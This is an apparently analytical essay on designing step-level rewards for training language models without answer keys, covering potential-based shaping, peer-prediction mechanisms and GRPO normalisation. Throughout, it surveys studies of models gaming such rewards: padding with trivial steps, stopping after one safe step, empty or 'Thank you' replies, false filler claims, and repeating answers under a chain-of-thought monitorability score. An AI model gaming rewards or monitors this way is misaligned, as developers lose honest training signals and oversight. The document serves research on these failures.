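Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards can guide a learner without changing what it should learn. Klassen (2016), in slides on that paper also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes an experiment in which an extra reward taught the wrong behaviour. The experimenters rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius.

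Ng and colleagues give every state a potential, Φ, and pay the learner for changes in it:

extra reward = γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

The discount factor γ reduces the value of later rewards. Without discounting, γ is 1, and riding away loses exactly as much reward as riding back gains, so riding in a circle gains nothing overall. Ng and colleagues prove that these rewards never change which policies are best, and that no other form of extra reward can guarantee this without further knowledge of the environment.

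For a language model, the state is the text written so far, as *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) sets it up. Start with the ordinary peer score, 0.92, paid at the end of the assessment. Let the potential of an unfinished text be the peer score it would receive if it stopped there, and let the potential of a finished response be zero. Without discounting, the extra rewards are then:

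step 1: 0 − 0 = 0

step 2: 1.10 − 0 = 1.10

step 3: 0 − 1.10 = −1.10

These add up to zero, so every complete response keeps its old total. Adding the final payment of 0.92 to the third one gives −0.18, and the results are exactly the step scores in the table.

Schoenebeck and Yu's guarantee for whole responses therefore carries over to step scores, under the same assumptions of a common prior and an expert who knows the true probabilities. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) note that the 1999 theorem covers a single agent. When several models are trained, each combination of complete responses still gives every model the same total reward as before, so all the equilibria remain, including the uninformative ones.

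The guarantee that honesty is favoured applies only to the total score, so a false step can score higher than a true one. Zhang warns against merging predictive value, information gain and causal contribution into one notion of "credit". The 1.10 for step 2 measures how well that step predicts a peer. It isn't evidence that the step is true, or that the author's own verdict depended on it.

The developer gets a more precise update by reinforcing each step according to the last column of the table, which adds the step's own score to all later ones. Compared with giving all three steps 0.92, this subtracts the score the response had accumulated before the step began. The step could not have affected that amount, so subtracting it does not bias the update. If each step were rewarded with its own score alone, the model would learn to ignore how a step helps later ones, and the guarantee would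 no longer apply.

Preserving the best policy also doesn't ensure fast learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross a small grid with a strip of lava. A potential based on the shortest path around obstacles sped up learning, but one based on straight-line distance gave no clear benefit and more than doubled deaths in the lava early in training. A potential based on an expert's guesses about half-finished arguments could work similarly poorly.

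### Could each step have its own guarantee?

The closest published mechanism for reports made in sequence is a prediction market that needs no outcome. In the market of Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, agents give probability forecasts one after another, and each sees the earlier forecasts. After every forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. The last few agents receive a flat fee. Each of the others earns the amount by which they improved on the previous forecast, with the final forecast standing in for the truth. If the final forecast for "fail" is 70%, an agent who moved the forecast from 50% to 60% earns

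0.7 × log(0.6/0.5) + 0.3 × log(0.4/0.5) = 0.06

This is the step score of design one, averaged over a forecast instead of computed from a single peer's response. Honesty is an equilibrium for every agent, so each step here has its own guarantee. But the proof requires a common prior, signals that are independent given the truth, and agents who each move only once. A model that writes a chain of reasoning moves many times and may receive no new evidence between steps. A developer could have a different model write each step, but separately trained models make many of the same errors.

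### Changes that break the additive property

Several common adjustments to step rewards change the total. The simplest is to reward each step for the level reached so far instead of the change in level. In the example, the rewards would be 0, 1.10 and 0.92, and a meaningless fourth sentence would add another 0.92.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem with a process reward model. When the researchers added its scores to a reward for correct answers, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to write long series of tiny steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. Its accuracy on MATH was 11.2% after one pass through the data, compared with 30.6% when only correct answers were rewarded. Replacing each score with the difference between the scores of adjacent steps, which bounds the total, brought accuracy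 back to 30.7%.

Dropping the negative scores is also risky, because it recreates the cyclist's problem. Khabibullaev and Dandekar prove that without negative scores, any cycle along which the potential changes earns a positive reward. If an assessment kept reversing itself, so that the expert's probability moved back and forth between 0.5 and 0.6, it would earn 0.18 each time the probability rose to 0.6.

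*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids such cycles by rewarding only gains above the previous best. It uses the log-probability of the known correct answer, where design one uses that of a peer's response. The gains then add up to the highest level the response reached rather than its final level (1.10 instead of 0.92 in the example), so step 3 lowers the level without a penalty. The paper limits this harm by applying the step rewards only to responses with a correct final answer, but nobody can check that in the subsidy example.

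Rescaling is harder to avoid because GRPO does it by default. The process version of GRPO subtracts the mean of all step scores in the group from each score, then divides by their standard deviation. Suppose that a group contains the three-step assessment and an identical text that its author has divided into six steps. Both total 0.92, and the mean over the nine steps is 0.20. After the subtraction, the totals are

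three steps: 0.92 − 3 × 0.20 = +0.31

six steps: 0.92 − 6 × 0.20 = −0.31

(with the mean unrounded), so training would favour the version with fewer line breaks.

Normalising each position separately can even reverse the ranking of two responses. For example, a response with step scores of 0, 1.10 and −0.18 has a higher total than one with 0.02, 0.50 and −0.10 (0.92 against 0.42). But in a group of two, normalisation turns the higher score at each position into +1 and the lower into −1, however small the gap, so the first response now totals −1 and the second +1. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) normalises information gains across the steps of each response, which can similarly hide how much the whole response achieved.

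Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows how serious this can be. Wang trained agents on tasks such as ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, and gave them a reward of 10 for completing a chore. The agents also predicted what they would observe next, and each step received an added reward of 0.1 times the change in the accuracy of these predictions. These added rewards could change an attempt's total by at most 0.1. But when every attempt in a group failed, they accounted for most of the differences in reward between steps, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarged those differences to the scale of differences in task reward.

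All eleven runs that kept both this reward and the normalisation collapsed. In ALFWorld, the agents' predictions became almost perfect while their success rate fell to about zero. Making the coefficient ten times smaller didn't help, because the division in the normalisation cancels the change. Removing only the division brought performance back to the level of training without the extra reward. The potential in these experiments depended on the agent's own predictions, so the 1999 theorem did not strictly apply. The comparison is still strong evidence that normalisation can make a small, bounded reward dangerous.

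It is safer to add the scores first and then apply a single scale to the whole group. This preserves the ranking of responses to the same prompt, but it still changes how much each prompt counts. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that GRPO's update therefore generally differs from the gradient of the original expected reward.

The developer should also keep the expert and the peers' responses fixed while scoring a group. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that potentials need extra structure to keep their guarantees if they change over time. If the expert is the model in training, the model could also raise its rewards by changing its probabilities instead of its reasoning.

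### Design two: comparing alternatives from the same point

The second design stops the assessment after step 1 and asks several peers to write the next step. The expert measures how much the author's step 2 helps predict a peer's step 2, given the text they all share. Each stopping point becomes a separate question with a source, a target and an expert. Under the usual assumptions, honesty is an equilibrium for each question taken by itself.

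The mechanism elicits the step that a model would naturally write next, so an honest report may still be unsound. Good assessors may also disagree about the order of an argument. If the author turns to the cost of the scheme while the peers turn to the firms' hiring plans, the author may score poorly even though everyone would eventually make both points.

The guarantee also covers only one step at a time, but the author's choice of step determines the next question, so an author could steer towards points where agreement earns a high score. For example, it could write that it will now name the best-known study of wage subsidies, if its peers would all name the same study and the expert would not. Steering can raise the total because the scores come from different comparisons and don't cancel as they do in design one.

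Scoring a step by where it leads avoids this problem. Other models finish the assessment several times from just before the step and several times from just after it, and each finished version receives an ordinary peer score. If the average rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the step scores 0.4. *Math-Shepherd* uses the same procedure with an answer key instead of a peer score. The average score of the completions is a potential, so the whole-response guarantee holds again, as long as the completing models stay fixed and the last step brings the total to the response's actual score. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) likewise recommends measuring progress with a model other than the one in training.

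The main drawback is the amount of computation required. A ten-step response has eleven points to measure from, including the start. If the developer samples eight completions from each of the first ten points, scoring that one response takes 80 extra responses.

GRPO already makes a rough version of this comparison. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that when responses in a group begin with exactly the same tokens, GRPO's update is the same as if the shared opening had received the average reward of those responses. If three responses share an opening and have peer scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the opening in effect gets a reward of 0.6. The proof assumes one update per batch and a loss that weights all tokens equally.

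Sullivan and Koller report that shared openings are common in mathematics training. They also find that an opening shared by many responses has too much influence on the update, so the opening of a good response can become less likely because most responses that share it turned out badly. Correcting for how often each opening occurs improved their results. Assessments of a policy, by contrast, will probably diverge within a sentence or two, so a developer would have to create the shared openings deliberately.

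### Design three: paying judges for verdicts on steps

In the third design, several judges label each step as sound or unsound. A multi-question mechanism, such as correlated agreement, rewards the judges, and their combined verdict is the author's reward.

The difficulty is that steps of one chain are not independent questions. As Srinivasan and colleagues note, multi-question mechanisms commonly assume a large number of independent tasks of the same kind. But an error in step 2 can undermine every step that relies on it. Suppose that half of all chains contain an early error, after which honest judges call every step unsound, and that they call every step in the other chains sound. The Dasgupta–Ghosh payment then depends on where the comparison steps come from:

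| Source of the comparison steps | Match on the same step | Match on different steps | Payment for honest judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same chain | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Different chains | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The developer should therefore take the comparison steps from different chains, preferably about different dossiers. But a judge who forms one impression of a chain and repeats it at every step would also earn 0.5 with this method. Comparisons within a chain remove the reward for such general impressions, just as comparing files of equal length removes the reward for reporting length, but they also bring back the dependence between questions that the proofs exclude.

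Even if the mechanism works perfectly, it guarantees honesty only from the judges. The step's author, like the generator in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, does best by writing what the judges will believe, even where they are wrong.

The model writing the steps can also be rewarded for steps that are true but useless. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) gave each sentence +1 if an automatic checker found it faithful to the source and −1 otherwise. The model responded by writing correct sentences that added no information, so the paper added a penalty for low information gain.

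Another remedy is to score a solution by its worst step. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a process reward model trained on human labels. When the step scores were added up, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at training step 25. Planning steps scored well, so the model had an incentive to write them without solving the problem. When the lowest step score was used instead, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates, and the model averaged 49.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, about the same as when it was trained with an answer key (48.3%).

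By update 270, however, the model had begun to exploit this reward too, sometimes responding with an irrelevant phrase such as "Thank you" or with nothing at all. Using the minimum removes the incentive to pad, but it encourages the model to commit to as little as possible. Cheng and colleagues reduced the problem by supplying correct answers for a tenth of the training questions.

### How an author could game the steps

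Under design one, an author who opens with "the subsidy will fail" may receive most of the credit for that first step. If it raises the expert's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the reasoning that follows earns nothing unless it improves the prediction further. Stating the conclusion first doesn't increase the total credit, but it leaves little reward during training for keeping the reasoning.

*Dr. Free* (2026), which trains models to write questions for search agents, suggests a remedy. Its reward compares how likely an answer is given the full evidence with how likely it is given the best shortcut. For the subsidy, the answer to predict would be a peer's full argument, and the shortcuts would be the bare verdicts "work" and "fail". An expert's assessment would earn a reward only if its reasoning predicted that argument better than either verdict alone.

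The score should subtract the higher of the two values, not the value for the author's own verdict. Otherwise, an author could state the wrong verdict, lowering the probability perhaps to 0.1, and then earn 1.39 by arguing it back up to 0.4. Subtracting the higher value requires additional expert calculations, and a reward that ignores everything below the shortcut gives no guidance to weak assessments. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) instead penalises a rewritten question if it makes the answer too much more predictable. A similar threshold for steps could penalise step 2 in the example, the most useful one.

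A repeated step should earn nothing, since it adds no information to what the expert has already read. *ReCEval* (2023) found that its measure of information gain dropped sharply at a repeated step. But repetition may make some language models more confident, and if a repeated step raised the expert's probability from 0.5 to 0.6, the author would earn 0.18 for it. A developer could have another model delete repeated claims before scoring. This requires running an extra model, which may also delete useful checks, such as a second calculation that confirms the first.

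Ambiguous step boundaries do little harm in design one if the developer adds up the scores before normalising them, because merging two steps merges their scores. They matter much more when the reward depends on the number of steps. In one version of their method, Cheng and colleagues subtracted a baseline that penalised responses with more steps, and the model learned to write everything as one step. Li and colleagues cut the text at the first line break after a roughly fixed number of tokens. This gives the model writing it less control over the boundaries, but a cut may fall in the middle of an argument.

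A preparatory step can be essential and still earn nothing. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) illustrates this with two random strings of bits and a third string that records where they differ. Either of the first two alone gives no information about the third, but together they determine it, so the chain rule gives all the credit to whichever comes second. In an assessment of a government scheme that pays firms to hire apprentices, one step might be that the scheme covers only contracts signed after 1 March, and another that firms normally sign theirs in April. Neither means much alone, but together they suggest that the government would pay for apprentices that firms would have hired anyway.

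Adding later scores to each step, as in the last column of the first table, gives the preparatory step its share of the credit. But it gives the same credit to any irrelevant sentence that comes first, and training can separate the two only by comparing many responses. A fairer method would use each step's Shapley value, which is its average contribution over every order in which the steps could appear. For ten steps, the expert would have to evaluate 1,024 subsets of the steps, many of which would make little sense as text.

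The most damaging problem is probably that the score can penalize an original step. A whole-response score already gives no reward for finding an arithmetic error that no peer has noticed. The step that reports the error can even lose credit, because a language model acting as expert might treat the correction as right and predict that the peers will agree with it. If the probability it assigned to their actual verdict then fell from 0.6 to 0.3, the author would lose 0.69 for a correct step.

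The developer could let the peers read the new step and revise their responses before scoring, so that a discovery earns a reward if it changes their minds. But their responses would then depend on the step as well as on their own signals. The data-processing argument for honesty would no longer hold, and a persuasive mistake could earn as much reward as a real discovery.

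## What have experiments on step-level rewards without answer keys found?

Several groups have trained models without an answer key, using scores for single steps or scores computed from them. Five papers from 2025 and 2026 come close to the three designs above, but none applies a peer-prediction mechanism with a proven guarantee of honesty to single steps. They use a judge's opinion, the model's own answers or another model's probabilities in place of the answer key, and each substitute gives the model a different way to score well without reasoning well.

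### A judge that never saw a label

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* builds a step scorer from the opinions of an ordinary language model. The judge, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, reads a solution step by step and gives a probability to the labels "+" (correct) and "−" (incorrect) after each step. The claim that the first error is at step j then gets the score

score(j) = log P("−" at step j) + Σ log P("+" at step t), summed over the steps t before j

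Suppose an assessment of the apprenticeship subsidy has three steps, and the judge gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 of being correct. The first error is at step 1 with probability 0.10, at step 2 with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and at step 3 with probability 0.11. The probability of no error is 0.25.

The researchers had the judge score about 13 solutions together, so that earlier solutions and their proposed labels served as examples for later ones. The joint score could be high when every solution had the same label, such as "no error", whatever the solutions contained, which closely resembles an uninformative equilibrium. They added a penalty that applies when more than about three quarters of the labels are "error in the first step" or "no error". A process reward model then learned to propose labels with high joint scores.

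On ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which the first error is known, the trained model did better than the judge working on one solution at a time. Its F1 score, which balances accuracy on flawed and correct solutions, rose from 49.8 to 58.3 on grade-school problems and from 26.6 to 39.8 on the hardest set. It found the first error in only 34% to 44% of the flawed solutions.

That seems to have been good enough for training. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks after reinforcement learning, in percent:

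| Model in training | Reward from an answer key | Reward from the unsupervised step scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6 | 54.3 |

The 48.6 comes from checkpoints saved before Qwen2.5-7B learned to exploit the reward. From about the 100th update, this model wrote one correct step and stopped. Asked to solve |2n − 7| = 3, it said there were two cases, solved neither, and received a score of 0.99. Training used Cheng and colleagues' lowest-step rule, under which a response with a single safe step has no weaker step to lower its score.

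A scorer with the same architecture as the unsupervised one, but trained on human step labels, failed sooner and more completely. By about the 30th update, Qwen2.5-7B was producing empty or nonsensical responses. To find out why, the researchers used ordinary supervised training to build a third scorer from the unsupervised scorer's labels. The empty responses disappeared, but the model now put its whole solution into one long step. This suggests that the kind of exploitation depends more on the labels than on the training method.

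The method resembles the third design, with one judge and no reward for that judge's honesty. No theorem shows that the judge or the writer of the steps has a reason to be truthful, and the writer does best by producing whatever the scorer accepts.

### Credit for approaching the model's own answer

A developer can also let the model's final answers stand in for the truth and reward the steps that lead to them. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Induced Outcome Potential*, do this for agents that search for documents over several turns:

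1. The agent answers the same question several times.
2. A model trained to judge whether one statement implies another groups the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Each group gets a weight proportional to its share of the answers × exp(η × support). Support measures how well the retrieved documents back the answer, and η sets how much that counts.
4. Each turn earns the change in the log-probability of the answer group that the attempt ends in, multiplied by that group's weight.
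5. The last turn also earns the weight itself.

Suppose five of eight attempts conclude that the subsidy will work, with support of 0.2 from the documents, and three conclude that it will fail, with support of 0.8. When η is 1, the weights are 0.48 for "work" and 0.52 for "fail", so the minority answer gets the larger weight because the documents support it more. In an attempt that ends in "fail", a turn that raises the probability of "fail" from 30% to 60% receives a reward of 0.52 × log 2, or 0.36. The same rise for "work" in an attempt that ends in "work" receives 0.33, so the turn rewards only slightly favour the better-supported answer.

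Hu and colleagues show that the turn rewards add up to the total change in potential. The theorem of Ng and colleagues still doesn't cover these rewards, because this potential depends on the answer the attempt will eventually give as well as the text so far. Rare answers can even receive more reward than common ones. An answer with a weight of 0.1 whose probability rises from 1% to 95% receives 0.46 over the attempt, while one with a weight of 0.7 that rises from 60% to 95% receives 0.32. The reward on the last turn has to correct this. The model being trained also supplies the probabilities, so it could raise its rewards just by shifting those probabilities.

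The experiments used seven sets of factual questions, with the answers hidden during training. On average, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with step-level rewards gave exactly the right answer 36.0% of the time, compared with 34.4% after training on a majority vote and 37.1% after training with the answer key. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 38.8% with either step-level rewards or the answer key, and 37.4% with a majority vote.

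To test whether crediting single turns caused the gain, Hu and colleagues added up the same rewards and gave the total to every turn. This lowered the smaller model's average accuracy from 36.0% to 35.1%. Accuracy on one benchmark, 2WikiMultiHopQA, fell from 36.7% to 28.7%, which more than accounts for the drop. On the other six, the version without turn-level credit averaged slightly higher, at 36.2% against 35.9%. Turn-level credit should help most on questions that need several searches, but two of the other benchmarks of this kind showed almost no difference and a third favoured the version without it. I think this is weak evidence for turn-level credit.

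 A more lenient measure, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, favoured it on six of the seven benchmarks.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) also looks at how a response approaches its answer, but compares that answer with the other answers the model produces. The model solves a problem several times. At each step of each solution, a program measures how probable each sampled answer has become. Consistency is the share of steps at which the solution's own answer is the most probable. Volatility is the position of the last step at which it isn't, as a share of the solution's length. If a solution has ten steps and its own answer is the most probable at all except the third and fourth, its consistency is 0.8 and, counting positions from zero, its volatility is 0.3.

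Correct solutions were far more consistent than incorrect ones, with an average consistency of 0.82 versus 0.24 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. However, a popular answer is likely to lead from the first step, and popular answers are usually right on these benchmarks. The averages don't isolate the questions on which the most popular answer is wrong, which would test whether this kind of reward is useful.

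The steps also lose their separate scores before training. All solutions with the same answer form a group and receive the same main reward. To calculate it, Zhang and colleagues treat each solution as an arrow whose length is its consistency and whose angle is its volatility, add up the arrows, and divide the total's length by the number of solutions. This penalises differences in volatility within a group, although it was meant to penalise volatility itself. Turning every arrow by the same angle doesn't change the total's length, so a group in which every solution has a volatility of 0.9 earns as much as one in which every solution has 0.1, if their consistency is equal.

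Averaged over seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and common sense, the accuracy after training was, in percent:

| Model | Majority vote | Consistency and volatility | Answer key (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 45.3 | 45.6 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 54.4 | 55.0 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.5 | 64.0 | 63.7 |

For both Qwen models, more than half of the lead over majority voting comes from one extra problem solved on a 40-problem benchmark. The more useful finding is that the reward continued to identify correct answers during training, while the majority-vote reward became less accurate. Zhang and colleagues offer no guarantee that honest reasoning receives the highest reward.

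### How predictable a text is to another model

The experiments described so far required either short answers that a program could compare or solutions that a judge could mark right or wrong. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) removes both requirements by rewarding each token in a response with the log-probability that a second model, the verifier, assigns to it. GRPO then compares each token's reward with those of the tokens at the same position in the other responses to the prompt.

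This looks like peer prediction, but the verifier reports nothing about the question, and the score doesn't subtract a base rate. For a whole response, Gorbett and Shirazi derive the expected reward as

expected reward = −(entropy of the model's responses) − (divergence of the model from the verifier)

The first term rewards the model for writing less varied text, and the second moves it closer to the verifier. Without other constraints, the best strategy is always to write the verifier's most probable response. If the verifier gives "work" a probability of 0.7 and "fail" 0.3, an assessor earns −0.36 for "work" and −1.20 for "fail", whatever they found in the dossier. The reward therefore gives an assessor with a minority view the same reason to lie as a payment for matching does.

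The token-level version has less theoretical support, and Gorbett and Shirazi call it a heuristic. It ranks tokens at the same position in different responses against each other, even though the fortieth words of two essays may be unrelated. It also gives a token no credit for what it makes possible later in the response. All the reported experiments use this version, so they can't show whether scoring single tokens is better than scoring the whole response.

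They are still the only experiments among the five papers that train mainly on open-ended requests. Small models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters practised on prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of instructions, without any of its preference labels. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared responses to 805 other prompts, with ties counting as half a win:

| Model before training | Win rate of the trained version against it |
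|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 71.4% |
| OLMo-1B-SFT | 61.4% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 61.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 52.5% |

As a control, Gorbett and Shirazi trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with a verifier whose weights were random. The trained model still beat the untrained one 55.8% of the time. When the verifier had real weights, the win rate was at least 59.2%, so the verifier's knowledge matters for this model. The three smallest gains in the table are no larger than the gain from the random verifier, although that control used a different starting model. With 805 prompts, the standard error is up to 1.8 points.

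Gorbett and Shirazi say that their method matches DPO, which needs preference labels. But in direct comparison, their version of OLMo lost to the DPO version more often than it won. Its win rate was 44.0%, up from 40.8% before training.

One of their examples shows that the reward can teach a model to add false claims. Asked for the capital of Australia, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct answered "Canberra" and stopped. After training, it added that Canberra is the country's largest city, lies on the northern coast and has more than 3 million inhabitants. All three additions are false, but sentences like them often follow the name of a capital. Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that the model could drift towards the verifier's style over longer training, which they did not test.

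### Telling a model how its reasoning is scored

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, reward a chain of reasoning for making the model's own answer easier to predict. For a group of 16 chains, the score is

log P(answer given its own chain) − log(average of P(answer given each chain in the group))

With four chains, suppose an answer has probability 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after each of the other three. The average is 0.35, so the score is log(0.8/0.35), or 0.83. If the answer has probability 0.8 after every chain, the score is zero. A model that always gives the same answer therefore scores zero, as under the Dasgupta–Ghosh payment. But the score is based on the model's own answer, so a chain that leads clearly to a wrong answer scores well. Anwar and colleagues add this score to an ordinary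 task reward, which has to reward correctness. They give one score to the whole chain.

Their most relevant experiment tested whether a model exploits the score when told about it. They trained GPT-OSS-120B for 500 steps on GPQA with three prompts. One was ordinary, one told the model that the evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable, and one described the calculation and how a model might exploit it.

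| Reward | Prompt | Chains that a judge called deliberate gaming | Chains that state the answer at least twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the information score | Ordinary | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| With the information score | States the aim | 0.9% | 55.1% |
| With the information score | Describes the calculation | 1.1% | 26.0% |
| Task reward only | Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Task reward only | Describes the calculation | 0.0% | 2.0% |

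Anwar and colleagues conclude that current models do not seem to game the score. The first column of percentages supports this, but it counts only chains in which a judge saw an intention to exploit the grading. Behaviour changed much more than stated intention did. Under the prompt that describes the calculation, repeated answers were 13 times as common with the information score as without it, so the prompt alone can't explain them. The prompt that states the aim has no such control.

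Repetition raised the average score only slightly, from 0.051 with the ordinary prompt to at most 0.064, probably because an answer that many chains reach is predictable without the repetition. This result is reassuring about the score for 500 training steps, but majority-vote training has sometimes broken down only after that many.

### A human-written answer as a trusted peer

Rewards based on a reference text fall between an answer key and a peer score. Suppose an experienced official has written an assessment of the subsidy. A developer can use it as the target in the scheme of source, target and expert, and reward a model's reasoning for making the official's text more probable. The official does not adapt to the model, so the model can't raise its score by getting everyone to give the same empty answer. If the expert's probabilities are exact, the data-processing argument also applies,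 and no distortion of the model's signal can raise its expected score. However, the model is still rewarded for predicting the official's mistakes.

The probability of a short reference answer can already be used to reward single turns. Hu and colleagues compared their method with IGPO, which rewards each search turn for raising the probability of the correct answer. IGPO averaged 36.9% with the smaller model and 40.1% with the larger one, against 37.1% and 38.8% for a reward based only on the final answer. RLPR, a 2025 method they cite, uses the probability of a reference answer to reward a whole chain of reasoning.

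Long references are harder to score. A text of 300 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a total probability of about 10⁻⁹⁰, so differences between responses are too small to use unless the developer takes logarithms or averages over tokens. But logarithms can give more credit for style than for the verdict. Reasoning that only makes the official's style easier to guess, raising each token's probability from 0.50 to 0.51, gains 300 × log(0.51/0.50), or 5.9. Raising the probability of the one word that states the verdict from 0.2 to 0.8 gains only 1.4. A synopsis or a standard format could remove some of the credit for style, as in the text-scoring methods of Lu and colleagues. The developer could also skip the reward and fine-tune the model directly on the official's text, which takes much less compute, so a likelihood reward is worth using only if it works better than fine-tuning.

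### Faithful steps and constant answers

A supplied document can also partly substitute for the truth, because a program can check whether each sentence agrees with it. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* used this kind of reward, and its model learned to write faithful sentences that said nothing new. The paper also shows that final answers are a poor guide to the steps. On questions about news articles, a judge considered a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers faithful to the article 67% of the time. Only 6% of the model's reasoning chains were faithful in every sentence, and in 39% the sentences that mattered most to the answer were all faithful.

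To see whether these errors were harmful, the researchers had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on unfaithful sentences from chains with correct answers. The model failed 59% of these tests. This figure overstates the average harm, because GPT-5.2 wrote five questions for each case and the researchers kept the one that caused the most errors.

Their training method scores each sentence only if the final answer is correct, and otherwise applies the answer's reward to the whole response. It also cuts a chain of reasoning off before its first unfaithful sentence and has the model continue from there, which gives GRPO two responses with the same opening to compare. On five sets of questions, average accuracy rose from 44.9% to 62.3%, and the share of faithful answers from 66.2% to 79.8%. This is a good result for step rewards, but the method needs an answer key. For the subsidy, a checker could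 confirm that a sentence matches the dossier, but the method could not reward that sentence individually because there would be no correct answer to check the final answer against.

An exact answer key doesn't prevent collapse either. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on chains of price comparisons. Half the problems could not be solved from the information given, and the right answer to those was "Unknown". After training with GRPO and a reward for correct final answers, all three models got every unsolvable problem right and every solvable one wrong, as if they had always written "Unknown".

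The solvable problems were so hard that the models almost never found a right answer for GRPO to reinforce. When the researchers added a correct chain of reasoning to every group, overall accuracy rose from 50% to between 61% and 99%. A constant answer may therefore mean that the model never produced anything better to learn from, and doesn't prove that a label-free reward is at fault. A developer without correct chains can't apply the same remedy.

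### Why researchers hide labels they already have

Researchers who train without labels still need to know whether the model has improved. Most of them therefore take questions with known answers, hide the answers from the training program, and bring them back for the evaluation:

| Method | Stand-in for the truth | What gets its own score | Training tasks | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
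| *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* | A judge's labels | Each step | Mathematics | Answer keys and known errors |
| Hu and colleagues | Groups of the model's own answers | Each search turn | Factual questions | Answer keys |
| Zhang and colleagues | The model's other answers | Each group of responses with the same answer | Mathematics | Answer keys |
| Gorbett and Shirazi | A second model's probabilities | Each token | Open-ended instructions | Two language-model judges |
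| Anwar and colleagues | The model's own answer | Each chain | Programming, mathematics and science | Tests, answer keys and a judge |

Hiding the labels is a sensible way to test the specific claim that the update itself doesn't need them. Researchers can still use the labels to compare the method directly with an answer-key reward and to detect when a model has begun to exploit its score. Without labels, the rising reward of a majority vote would look like success.

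Hidden labels can still influence an experiment, for example if researchers use accuracy to choose the settings or decide when to stop. Mytsyk and colleagues needed correct answers to find a usable version of one of their five models. The models also have knowledge from earlier training. A judge that can recognise a bad algebraic step has probably learned from a lot of mathematics with known solutions, and may be much worse at recognising a bad inference about employers.

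The relation between agreement and truth can also change from one kind of question to another. Suppose that a reward favours the peers' view 80% of the time, and the opposite view otherwise. If the peers are right on 90% of the test questions, the reward favours the right view on

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

of them. If the peers share a misconception about subsidies and are right on only 40% of policy questions, the figure falls to

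0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44%

The reward would behave the same way in both cases, so no one could tell them apart from the scores. A harder test would hide the labels of questions that most models are known to get wrong, and check whether a correct minority answer survives training.

Accuracy on final answers is also a weak measure of how well a reward model judges steps. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each problem and a process reward model chose one, the unsupervised scorer reached 60.1% accuracy. Nine scorers trained with labels reached between 60.0% and 60.8%, while perfect choices would have reached 69.1%. Reward models that differ greatly in how well they locate errors can score about the same on such a test. Evaluating the steps requires solutions with marked errors, which are scarce outside mathematics.

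Training on open-ended requests avoids the artificial setting, but the evaluation then also needs a substitute for the truth. Gorbett and Shirazi used two judges from different companies, which helps protect against either judge's individual biases but not against any bias toward fluent, predictable prose that both share with the verifier.
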